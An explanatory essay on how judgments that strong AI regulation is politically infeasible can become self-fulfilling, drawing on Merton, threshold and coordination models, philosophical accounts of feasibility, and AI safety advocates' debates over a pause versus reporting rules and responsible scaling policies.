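# Self-fulfilling judgments of political feasibility in AI regulation debates

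## What political feasibility means and how a judgment about it can come true

Debates about regulating artificial intelligence are partly about what governments would agree to. Some people who work on AI policy think a pause in building the most capable AI systems would be best, but they believe it cannot pass, so they ask for rules that make companies report what they are doing. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, wrote in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that they kept meeting this reasoning among AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. People also told them that anyone who endorsed an extreme-sounding proposal would lose credibility when arguing for modest ones.

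Advocates who ask for weaker rules because they think strong ones cannot pass may be right. If no campaign could overcome the obstacles to strong rules, asking for less at least gets something. But their judgment may also help to make itself true. If most of the people able to push for a pause decide that it cannot pass, few of them argue for it, and it does not pass. The judgments that matter most are those of *elites*, the people whose choices shape which policies are considered: politicians and their staff, officials, funders, company leaders, experts and the leaders of advocacy groups.

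*Strong regulation* means rules that can stop or delay the building or release of an AI model, such as licences, tests that can block a model, a pause or a ban. *Light regulation* requires companies to report or disclose information but gives no one the power to stop a model. An *incremental demand* is an advocate's request for a modest policy they think can pass now, instead of a stronger one they would prefer.

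### Political feasibility

In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (1969), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror distinguished three meanings of political feasibility. It can mean how much power an actor, such as a senator, a company or a campaign group, has to influence a policy and get it carried out. It can also mean the probability that a particular policy will be carried out, or the range of policies open at a particular time, which may be wider or narrower a year later.

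"A pause is infeasible" could therefore mean that the speaker's organisation is too weak to get one, that a pause is unlikely no matter who asks for it, or that it is not under consideration this year. These claims call for different responses. An organisation that is too weak alone might still win a pause as part of a coalition, and if the obstacle is that a pause is not under consideration this year, it might be worth preparing for next year.

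Dror also listed what shapes feasibility: the capacities and intentions of the main actors, public opinion and other pressures, the way the actors interact, and the rules they operate under. Intentions are the awkward item. An advocate who forecasts that a pause will fail, and drops it for that reason, has changed one of the inputs to the forecast. An engineer who estimates the strength of a beam does not change the steel, and Ron (2025), in *Political Feasibility*, objects for a related reason to treating other people's motives as if they were building materials. (Philosophers disagree about much else here, including whether feasibility judgments have one function or, as Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues, several.)

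*Political feasibility* is how likely a government is to adopt and keep a policy if the people able to push for it do so. A licensing bill, for example, might have a 30% chance with a full campaign behind it and a 1% chance with none. If everyone has dropped the bill, someone who puts its chance at 1% is right about the current odds, but its feasibility is still 30%.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

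The sociologist Robert Merton named the general idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, a sound institution with plenty of liquid assets. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their money, and the queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank can repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He added that whoever predicted the bank's collapse will cite it as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error".

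Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of the excluded workers, who had few other jobs open to them, then took work from employers facing strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had since admitted Black members. To test whether a political judgment is self-fulfilling, one would likewise want to know what happened when people stopped acting on it.

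Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a belief was self-fulfilling by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A teacher's expectation that a pupil will do well is self-fulfilling if it leads the teacher to teach the pupil better and the pupil improves as a result. If the pupil would have done just as well with a sceptical teacher, the expectation is merely accurate. Biggs thinks self-fulfilling prophecies are so hard to identify because the two cases look identical to the teacher. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief simply reflected the facts.

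A *self-fulfilling judgment* about policy is one that comes true because people act on it, and would not have come true otherwise.

A judgment that a policy is infeasible can be correct without contributing to the policy's failure. Suppose a president is certain to veto any licensing bill and Congress is certain to lack the votes to override. A lobbyist who advises against spending a year on licensing has not caused its failure. The veto is a *structural obstacle*, which would block the policy even if everyone believed it could pass.

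A pessimistic judgment can also defeat itself. Merton mentioned in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. For example, supporters who hear that a bill is about to fail may start phoning their representatives. The same forecast could demoralise one audience and mobilise another, so knowing that someone made it is not enough to tell what effect it had.

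People can also call a policy infeasible in bad faith. A company lobbyist who privately fears that a pause could pass may announce that it never will, to discourage the people asking for one. The lobbyist doesn't believe the claim, but it can still come true through the people who do. Biggs counts such cases as self-fulfilling so long as the hearers mistake the claim for a description. The speaker's sincerity and the claim's effect therefore need separate evidence.

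False beliefs make themselves true less often than Merton's parable suggests, at least for banks. Biggs reviewed statistical studies of American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set the parable. The banks that failed had already differed from those that survived, and there was scant evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but solvent banks generally kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about their finances. Research on schools shows a similar pattern. When experimenters persuaded teachers at the start of the year that randomly chosen pupils had high potential, those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests. But the expectations teachers form on their own are usually accurate.

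This gives some support to the view that strong AI rules simply faced long odds. Experienced lobbyists and congressional staff might, like the large depositors, have better information than outsiders. But they might not, because they can check a vote count more easily than they can check what voters would accept after a campaign that nobody has run.

### The Overton window

Advocates who make a modest request often explain that a stronger one lies outside the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without looking extreme. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organisation that casts no votes could influence policy, according to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025). He ranked the possible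 policies on an issue from most to least government intervention and observed that only a group of neighbouring policies was politically acceptable at any one time. After his death in 2003, his colleagues named the idea for him.

In the Mackinac Center's account of the Overton window, politicians mostly react to what society already accepts. Policy change follows political change, which follows social change, and a politician who steps outside the window early usually faces a hard re-election campaign. In popular use, politicians move the window themselves, which Overton's colleague Lehman (2009) called "a rare and special case" when correcting the television host Glenn Beck. The Center's example of a successful shift is drink-driving in the United States, where the campaign that Candace Lightner began in 1980 took decades.

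That account partly supports the cautious advocate, because pressing politicians to adopt an idea now is probably a waste of effort if it is far outside the window. The Center recommends building support in the wider society first. But the account gives no reason to stop arguing for the idea in public. Lehman presented the window to think-tank staff as a way to understand how they could shift policy. Leahy and Gabe bluntly tell their colleagues "YOU ARE the Overton window" because experts and advocacy groups are among the forces that move it.

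The model also depends on what politicians believe, since they avoid policies they think will cost them votes and may be wrong about which those are. The Center offers no way to measure where the window's edges lie, so a claim that a policy is "outside the Overton window" is usually somebody's estimate, even when it sounds like a finding.

### The range of AI rules

By late 2026 American lawmakers had enacted or proposed rules along most of the range from disclosure to prohibition. From lightest to strongest:

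- **Disclosure.** California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, lets AI companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and report incidents, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.
- **Audit.** Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
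- **Duty of care.** Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, under a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- **Power to block.** The same Senate draft would let the government stop the release of certain models that it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in court. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a narrower version, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes as covering only imminent threats of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
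- **Licensing.** Companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered.
- **Pause.** The Sanders–Casar bill would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place.
- **Ban.** Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to prohibit permanently any AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

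Disclosure and audits are light regulation. The power to block a model, and anything beyond it, is strong regulation, although Anthropic's version of that power would stop a model only in rare circumstances. A duty of care falls in between because it constrains how a company builds a model but does not itself give an official the power to block one.

Some people want light regulation for its own sake. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Someone who holds that view and asks for disclosure is asking for what they want, not making an incremental demand.

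### How the loop would work

Suppose that many elites do privately prefer a pause. The judgment that it cannot pass could then come true in these steps:

1. Advocates, funders and staff judge that a pause cannot pass.
2. They ask for reporting rules, and many of them keep quiet about what they would prefer.
3. Lawmakers and the public hear respected experts ask for reporting rules. They conclude that the experts think such rules are enough, and that only a fringe wants more.
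4. People who might have backed a pause see few credible allies. A legislator finds no expert willing to testify for it, and a funder finds no serious organisation working on it.
5. The pause fails, or nobody introduces it.
6. Elites take this as proof that a pause was never possible, and they start the next round surer than before.

Leahy and Gabe report an experience of the third step: they were told many times that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community did not want to stop. Their main complaint concerned responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise safety measures as their models grow more capable. The research group ARC had presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and by their account AI companies used that framing against them. Leahy and Gabe have a stake in the debate, and they do not say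 how many people privately agreed with them.

One reader objected to the essay by comparing the situation to wanting a $20 minimum wage and campaigning for $15, which is dishonest only if the campaigner hides the preference for $20. This separates asking for less from concealing that one wants more, a distinction missing from the second step. An advocate who supports a reporting bill while saying openly that a pause would be better misleads lawmakers much less. Another reader suggested, more simply, that many of the silent people may not have believed that AI development should stop, in which case the loop never begins.

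The loop can also fail at the fourth step. A modest proposal may attract allies who would not have supported a pause, and those allies may later support more. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and say outright that it should not be the final policy on advanced AI. If this approach works, asking for less in 2025 will have made strong regulation more likely.

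Merton thought people could break such a circle only by giving up the belief that started it. He doubted that goodwill or an educational campaign would be enough, because the belief seems like an observation to those who hold it. In the AI case, they could support it by pointing to bills that failed or that nobody wrote.

### Four questions for testing a case

Plenty of policies fail after somebody has predicted that they would. To tell whether the prediction contributed, one has to ask:

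1. Who judged what infeasible?
2. Did advocates ask for less because of that judgment?
3. Did asking for less lower the chance of the stronger policy?
4. Would something else have blocked it anyway?

It is easy to be wrong about whether the judgment caused the smaller demand, because infeasibility is a convenient reason to give. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's treatment of schooling. White Americans may have denied Black children a decent education out of hostility and used a belief in their inferiority to rationalise it. If so, correcting the belief would have changed little. Similarly, an organisation might say that a pause cannot pass when its real reason for demanding less is that it wants to keep good relations with AI companies.

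The Sanders–Casar bill shows how the questions apply to a live case. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Because his stated concern was getting the policy right, his comment does not count, without further evidence, as asking for less because the bill could not pass.

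It is hard to say whether the lack of such endorsements hurt the bill, since some employees of AI companies publicly backed it. Not all elites were cautious either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a global slowdown that same month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes* (2026).

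The most likely independent obstacle was the White House. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. This resistance, together with a Republican majority in Congress, could have been enough to stop the bill whatever advocates did. But a president's opposition is less fixed than the constitutional rule for overriding a veto. If it depends partly on what the president thinks voters and industry will accept, public statements by advocates and company leaders could help change it.

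## Theory: when a policy fails because people expect it to fail

Opposite forecasts about the same bill can each be self-fulfilling. Suppose that 100 equally influential advocacy groups each choose between backing a weak bill and backing a strong one. The weak bill is worth 40 points and is sure to pass. The strong bill passes with probability *p* and is worth 100 points if it passes and nothing if it fails. A group that assumes it cannot affect *p* compares 40 with 100 × *p*, and backs the strong bill only if *p* is at least 0.4.

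Suppose 70 of the groups follow this rule. Another 10 always back the strong bill, perhaps because they think weak rules are worthless, and 20 never do, perhaps because they dislike it. Suppose also that allies make each other's work more effective, so that the chance of passage is the square of the share of groups backing the bill. A coalition twice as large is then four times as likely to win.

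If everyone expects the strong bill to have a 1% chance of passing, the 70 groups choose the weak one. Only the 10 committed groups back the strong bill, so the share of groups backing it is 0.1 and its true chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If everyone expects a 64% chance, the 70 groups also back the strong bill, so the share is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Both forecasts are accurate, although the groups want the same things and face the same legislature in each case.

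Any other forecast turns out wrong, and correcting it moves people towards one of these two. If everyone expects 30%, the 70 groups still stay away, the true chance is 1%, and people will expect less next time. If everyone expects 50%, the groups join, and the true chance is higher than that.

| Forecast everyone shares | Groups backing the strong bill | True chance | True chance with a likely veto |
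|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 80 | 64% | 12.8% |
| 64% | 80 | 64% | 12.8% |

The 70 groups would do better on average with the hopeful forecast, which gives them 64 points instead of 40, though also a 36% chance of nothing. But none of them can get there alone. One group that switches raises the chance from 1% to 1.21%. The chance passes 40% only when 64 groups back the bill, so 54 of the 70 would have to move together. Nobody has to be timid, dishonest or mistaken for the strong bill to fail. (Two countries that would each restrain AI only if they expected the other to do so have a similar problem.)

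### Adding a likely veto

Now suppose a president would probably veto the strong bill, cutting its chance of passage to a fifth of what it was at every level of support. With 80 groups behind it, the bill has a chance of 0.2 × 0.64, or 12.8%. That is well below 40%, so the 70 groups are right to prefer the weak bill. If enthusiasm led them all to expect 64%, they would soon learn that the true chance was 12.8% and leave, and the chance would drop to 0.2%. Only the pessimistic outcome lasts, and the obstacle is structural. The bill could still pass, but no amount of shared confidence would make backing it worthwhile.

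With a weaker obstacle, both outcomes would still be possible. The hopeful forecast holds as long as the multiplier is at least 0.625, since 0.625 × 0.64 is 0.4. The groups can therefore still succeed together if the president has a 35% chance of vetoing the bill, but not if the chance is 40%. An election could change which case applies, and the groups might not notice, because a bill that few groups back almost always fails in both.

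The result also depends on how much a defeat is worth. If a failed strong bill still brought benefits worth 20 points, such as new allies or a decent bill the following year, the 70 groups would need only a 25% chance of success to back it, instead of 40%. With the likely veto in place, a full campaign would be worthwhile only if defeat were worth at least 31 points. Disagreements about whether to make bold demands may be mostly about the value of a defeat.

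An observer cannot tell from a correct forecast of failure whether the veto threat exists. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Everyone expects the strong bill to fail, only 10 groups back it, and it fails. Failure had a 99.8% chance with the veto threat and a 99% chance without it, so the observer's confidence that the threat exists should rise only to 50.2%. Ten such failures would raise it to 52%. Even a lobbyist who had correctly predicted all ten would have learned almost nothing about whether the threat exists.

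The observer would learn much more from a single full campaign. If 80 groups backed the bill, confidence in the veto should rise from 50% to 71% if the bill failed and fall to 17% if it passed. But groups that expect failure have no reason to run the campaign. Without one, the observer has to look for evidence about the obstacle itself, such as firm commitments from the president or the result of a similar campaign elsewhere.

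### Forecasts, thresholds and hidden preferences

Social scientists worked out the main parts of this model decades ago. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish an accurate forecast when voters react to it. Some voters may switch to the predicted winner, and others to the underdog. Simon showed that an accurate forecast still exists, provided that a small change in the published figure never makes the result jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same argument for public forecasts more generally, including price forecasts, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

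The result that each published forecast would produce can be plotted as a curve, with forecasts along the bottom of the graph and results up the side, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because forecast and result are equal there. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast would come true if published.

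The curve can also meet the diagonal several times, as it does at 1% and 64% in the model of the two bills. That curve jumps at 40% because all 70 groups switch at the same point. If their switching points varied a little, a smooth curve would also cross the diagonal near 40%, but any small error there would send the groups towards one of the other two outcomes. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani wanted to know whether a public forecaster could be right at all. When there are two lasting outcomes, a forecaster whom everyone believes will be right whichever one they announce, so accuracy gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

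Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains why a campaign's failure is weak evidence of how many people would have joined it. In its example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot no matter what, another will riot once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one example is replaced with someone who needs two, the instigator riots alone. The two crowds have almost identical dispositions, but a reporter would describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful bystanders watching a troublemaker.

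Support can also build gradually in Granovetter's example, unlike in the model of the two bills. If some groups would back a strong bill at a 5% chance of passing and others at 10% or 20%, a few new supporters could bring in more, and 54 groups would not have to move at once. However, a single gap between these thresholds can stop the process, and nobody can easily see the gaps beforehand.

The groups in the model have no reason to hide their preferences, but people sometimes do. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Each person who does this makes dissent look rarer, and so riskier for the next person. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a policy debate, preference falsification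 could lead even a careful observer who asked every group for its view to underestimate the support for a strong bill.

In Granovetter's and Kuran's models, people change what they do in public while their private attitudes stay the same. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, let attitudes change too, along with each person's *second-order belief*, which is a belief about what other people believe. *Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the group thinks. Each person in their model can publicly support a new norm (*x* = 1), publicly support the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and picks the option with the highest utility:

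*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the material benefit of the new norm and *c* is how much a person loses by speaking. The person's attitude is *y*, which runs from −1 (favoring the old norm) to 1 (favoring the new one), and *ỹ* is their estimate of the average attitude. *k*₁ is the weight they give to being true to themselves, and *k*₂ is the weight they give to fitting in.

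For example, if the benefit is 0, the cost is 0.3 and both weights are 0.5, someone who mildly favours the new norm (*y* = 0.4) but thinks others mildly oppose it (*ỹ* = −0.4) would get a utility of 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3 from speaking up. Silence gives 0, so they stay silent. If they thought others mildly favoured the norm too (*ỹ* = 0.4), speaking up would give 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, and they would speak.

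In the simplest version, attitudes stay fixed and people judge what others think by what they see them do. Gavrilets and colleagues found that this version can have two stable outcomes, one where only supporters of the new norm speak and one where only supporters of the old norm do. The starting point determines which occurs, as in the model of the two bills.

In simulations of 10,000 people whose attitudes and beliefs could change, misperception of other people's attitudes first grew and then shrank. It could arise even when everyone spoke honestly, because attitudes changed faster than beliefs about them. Researchers have often found that politicians underestimate support for a policy. This may happen because support has grown recently, so it does not prove that supporters have kept quiet.

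In the long run the misperception disappeared, but the old norm sometimes survived despite the new norm's benefits. One reason is that people's attitudes drift towards what they do in public. If advocates are like the simulated people, someone who spends years asking only for reporting rules may come to think that reporting rules are enough. Telling them how many colleagues once wanted more would then change little.

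The trap also depends on people having only a few distinct options. In related models where people can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, the population always drifts to the option with the highest material payoff. This gives advocates of gradual change some hope if lawmakers can tighten disclosure rules little by little until they amount to real control, but less if giving an official the power to stop a model can't be done in small steps.

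All of this is theory. Gavrilets and colleagues chose their equations to fit ideas from psychology and describe them as stylised. They say that the timescale depends on how often people meet the issue, and estimate that 500 simulation steps could represent two or three months of decisions about recycling, or 10 to 40 years of occasional exposure to the abortion debate. The model therefore can't predict how long politicians will lag behind voters on AI.

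### Whether unwillingness to try makes a policy infeasible

Without the veto, the strong bill fails because 70 groups that would like it don't push for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a bill that fails for this reason is infeasible.

An action can be feasible even if it is unlikely. The philosopher David Estlund has a well-known example, which Carey discusses: dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. Calling the dance infeasible seems wrong, and equating feasibility with likelihood would also excuse people from their duties whenever they didn't feel like fulfilling them. Estlund therefore considers an action feasible for someone if a sustained attempt would usually succeed.

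*Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) applies this idea to politics with two tests, both quoted in Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016). The categorical test rules out a proposal only if it conflicts with a hard constraint, one that nobody could overcome, such as a law of nature. The comparative test ranks the remaining proposals by how likely they would be to succeed if the agent tried, given soft constraints, which people can change. In the model, the strong bill passes the categorical test with or without the veto, and on the comparative test it scores 64% without the veto and 12.8% with it. Neither test counts unwillingness to try against a proposal. Defining political feasibility by what would happen if the people able to push for a policy did so is a similar view.

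Stemplowska shows that this gives strange results for large groups. If everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, almost all of them would succeed, so getting them all to do it scores higher than a football team's plan to score a goal. By the same reasoning, a planner who wanted world peace should prefer a policy of everyone being kind to each other over reforming the UN's peacekeeping force. A campaigner makes a similar argument by saying that a pause is feasible because it would happen if all governments tried.

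Under her own proposal, an action is instead feasible for someone if some incentive, even one nobody could really offer, would lead them to try it and they would then be likely to succeed. This separates people who are merely unwilling from those who are unable, such as someone too exhausted to stay awake for any reward. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the action is wrong, who still count as able. A senator who would vote for a licensing bill to save her seat is therefore unwilling rather than unable, so her vote is feasible.

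Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, addresses the problem of large groups by asking who is acting. She measures how feasible an outcome is for an agent by how probable it would be if the agent took the best action open to them. The agent's own reluctance doesn't make the outcome less feasible, but other people's reluctance does, because it is part of the agent's situation. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to accept them as immigrants.

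An agent in her sense can be a person or an organised group, but not a crowd that can't make joint decisions. For example, a fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard's grapes before they spoil, even though no single picker can. In the model, a lone group that joins the strong bill has a 1.21% chance of success, while a federation able to commit 80 groups has a 64% chance. The groups may be able to form a federation, but until they do, no agent has a 64% chance. This is a problem for anyone who says that "we" could win a strong law if "we" tried.

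Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, rejects the assumption that people try. He points out that when people call a policy infeasible, they often mean that the political will is missing, as when an economist said that closing tax loopholes would be more politically feasible than raising taxes on millionaires. An account that assumes the will exists cannot explain such remarks. He also thinks it is a mistake to define feasibility with the aim of not excusing people from their duties, because one should first work out what feasibility is and then ask what it implies for those duties.

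Wiens treats feasibility as possibility within a budget. A shopper with $100 can buy 20 items at $5 or 10 at $10, but not both. A society likewise has limited money, technology, institutional capacity and motivation, and an outcome is feasible only if the society could get from its present resources to a combination that would produce it. A lack of political will can therefore make a policy infeasible, just as a lack of money can. But a society can also use its resources to build political will, for instance by spending money on incentives or reforming an institution so that cooperation becomes easier. On this account, a strong bill that nobody is pushing for may still be feasible, depending on whether anybody could build support for it and what they would have to give up to do so.

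Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), instead asks what people use the idea of feasibility for. He answers that calling something feasible marks it as worth deliberating about. People deliberate to settle what they will do by deciding, so an action is infeasible if deciding could not bring it about. For example, hitting a bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded is infeasible because success would be a fluke whatever one decided.

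On Southwood's account, something is infeasible if people are unable to decide to do it, not if they are merely unlikely to try. He will almost certainly never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a friend has warned him that they are dull, but he could decide to. His imaginary concert pianist, by contrast, has such a pathological aversion to the tune *Chopsticks* that she cannot bring herself to play it. A group is like the pianist if its members disagree too deeply ever to reach a joint decision, or if they have no means of making one. Groups that all want the strong bill and only doubt each other are more like Southwood with the novels, as long as they have somewhere to meet and decide.

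Southwood also notes in a footnote that when people wrongly judge something infeasible, the error tends to persist, because they don't deliberate about what they take to be infeasible and so never examine the mistake. Unlike the mechanism in the model, this one can operate with only one person. A single funder who wrongly rules out a pause will not commission the research that could correct the mistake.

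Carey replies to Southwood that people use feasibility judgments to decide what to deliberate about, but also to assign blame, make predictions and identify proposals that resemble ones that have worked elsewhere. Unwillingness matters for only some of these purposes. Suppose campaigners want to abolish the death penalty, and voters would respond to an argument about its cost but not to an appeal to human dignity. The voters could respond to the appeal, so their unwillingness doesn't excuse them. But the campaigners would be irresponsible to plan as though the voters were willing.

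This dispute about a word matters in practice because an advocate can shift from using the word for one purpose to using it for another. "Legislators won't vote for a pause" may be a sound reason for an advocate to work on something else this year. But it does not excuse the legislators or show that a group of legislators deciding how to vote should leave the pause off the agenda.

Carey warns that overly pessimistic predictions can lead people to settle for worse outcomes and make better ones harder to reach later. He also says that, for making predictions, the best account of feasibility is the one that most accurately predicts which proposals succeed. That test works when there is a veto to discover, but it can't be used to decide between 1% and 64% in the model without the veto, because each forecast is accurate if everyone shares it.

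The sociologist Erik Olin Wright made the general point in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) that the limits of social change, unlike physical limits, depend partly on what people believe about them. He distinguished whether an alternative would work if adopted from whether anyone could get it adopted, and argued that a convincing account of how it would work can itself make it easier to achieve. For AI, this would be a reason to draft a workable licensing scheme before anyone has the votes for it. But Wright claimed only that beliefs partly determine these limits, and the veto in the model is a limit that does not depend on them.

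### Believing the hopeful forecast

If either forecast, 1% or 64%, would be accurate once people shared it, may an advocate simply believe the hopeful one? In his essay collection *The Will to Believe* (1897), William James described a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap. A confident climber is more likely to land safely than a doubtful one. James thought it wise to believe in success, since the belief helps to bring it about.

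An advocate's confidence has less effect, because a bill's success depends on other people. If one group becomes hopeful while the others still put the bill's chance at 1%, the hopeful group is mistaken, since the chance remains about 1%. The group should treat the others' expectations as evidence.

Groups that decide together are closer to the climber. If 80 of them meet, agree to back the strong bill and have reason to trust each other, their agreement is good evidence that it has a 64% chance. If they instead drop the bill because "nobody will support it", they are treating their own choice as a fact outside their control. They could reasonably decide what to do first and then estimate the bill's chances.

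Announcing the hopeful forecast in order to make it true is harder to justify. A leader who tells a pessimistic movement that the bill will probably pass is saying something false, and if too few groups believe it, those that do will have given up a sure 40 points because of it. The leader could honestly say instead that the bill has a 1% chance now and would have a 64% chance with 80 groups behind it. The groups need both numbers. A pessimist who mentions only the 1% is accurate but leaves out the more useful one.

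The leader may not know whether the veto threat is real. In this invented example, if the groups back the strong bill together, they get 64 points on average without the veto and 12.8 with it, compared with 40 for the weak bill. The campaign is worth running only if they are at least 53% confident that there is no such veto. At even odds the weak bill is slightly better, unless the groups also value what they would learn from the campaign.

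Under the model's rule, someone who cannot influence the others should back the weak bill, and has no reason to feel that they have betrayed anyone. Lawford-Smith adds that an unlikely outcome can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough. At a 1% chance, the strong bill would have to be worth 4,000 points, instead of 100, to justify backing it. An advocate who believes that strong rules would prevent human extinction might well value them 100 times as much as a reporting law, and would then belong among the 10 groups that always back the strong bill.

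The rule is also flawed because it compares the odds of the two bills and ignores how much one group changes them. If the weak bill is going to pass anyway, another supporter adds nothing to it. Joining the strong bill raises that bill's chance by 0.21 percentage points, which is worth 0.21 points on the model's scale and is still better than nothing. If the weak bill would fail without the group, the group's support for it is worth 40 points. So a lone advocate should consider how much their support would change each bill's chance, as well as which bill is likelier to pass.

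The 70 groups could also coordinate by each signing a pledge to back the strong bill once a total of 64 groups had signed. Signing would take little effort, and no group would have to abandon the weak bill before then. But the pledge would not protect them from a veto they had failed to foresee, in which case they would have given up a certain 40 points for a 12.8% chance of 100.

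## What AI safety advocates said was feasible and what they asked for

Since March 2023, AI safety advocates have faced a similar choice between weak and strong measures. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The leading companies kept training, even though more than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

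Some people who shared the signatories' worries thought the request unrealistic. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Holly Elmore recalls that when she was starting the campaign group PauseAI US, the AI safety experts she consulted in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. When she pointed out that the idea had polled well, they answered that it lacked *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote. They also thought human extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement.

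Elmore wrote this three years later, names none of the experts, and runs a campaign that their advice would have discouraged. But a reader's comment on Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) contains a similar recollection. (Gabriel Alfour is the "Gabe" who signed its Effective Altruism Forum version.) The reader wrote that on the eve of the open letter, one of the most senior people in AI governance had called it stupid and said it would make later policy work much more difficult. That goes further than calling a pause unlikely, because it implies that asking for one does harm.

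### Leahy and Alfour's charge

Leahy and Alfour turned such complaints into an accusation. They said that many people in AI safety privately want AI progress to stop, but dismiss stopping as infeasible and promote companies' responsible scaling policies instead. Promoting these policies, they said, makes anyone who calls for a stop look like a crank.

Leahy and Alfour call this lying for personal gain, because the people who stayed quiet kept their influence. They accuse Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC and one of the main designers of scaling policies, of "the loudest silence". Leahy and Alfour had their own campaign to promote. A group called Control AI was attacking scaling policies in London that month, and its director also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture. But they offered a fair test, since anyone who wanted AI progress to stop could prove them wrong by saying so in public.

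Within days, two of the best-known supporters of scaling policies published their views. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, had spent months helping companies adopt the policies. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He meant a global pause, backed by regulation, that would also cover chip production and better algorithms and might last decades. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) called an immediate pause the safest action in an ideal world, but thought companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting danger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, commented that he would press a magic button to stop all progress towards human-level AI for 50 years.

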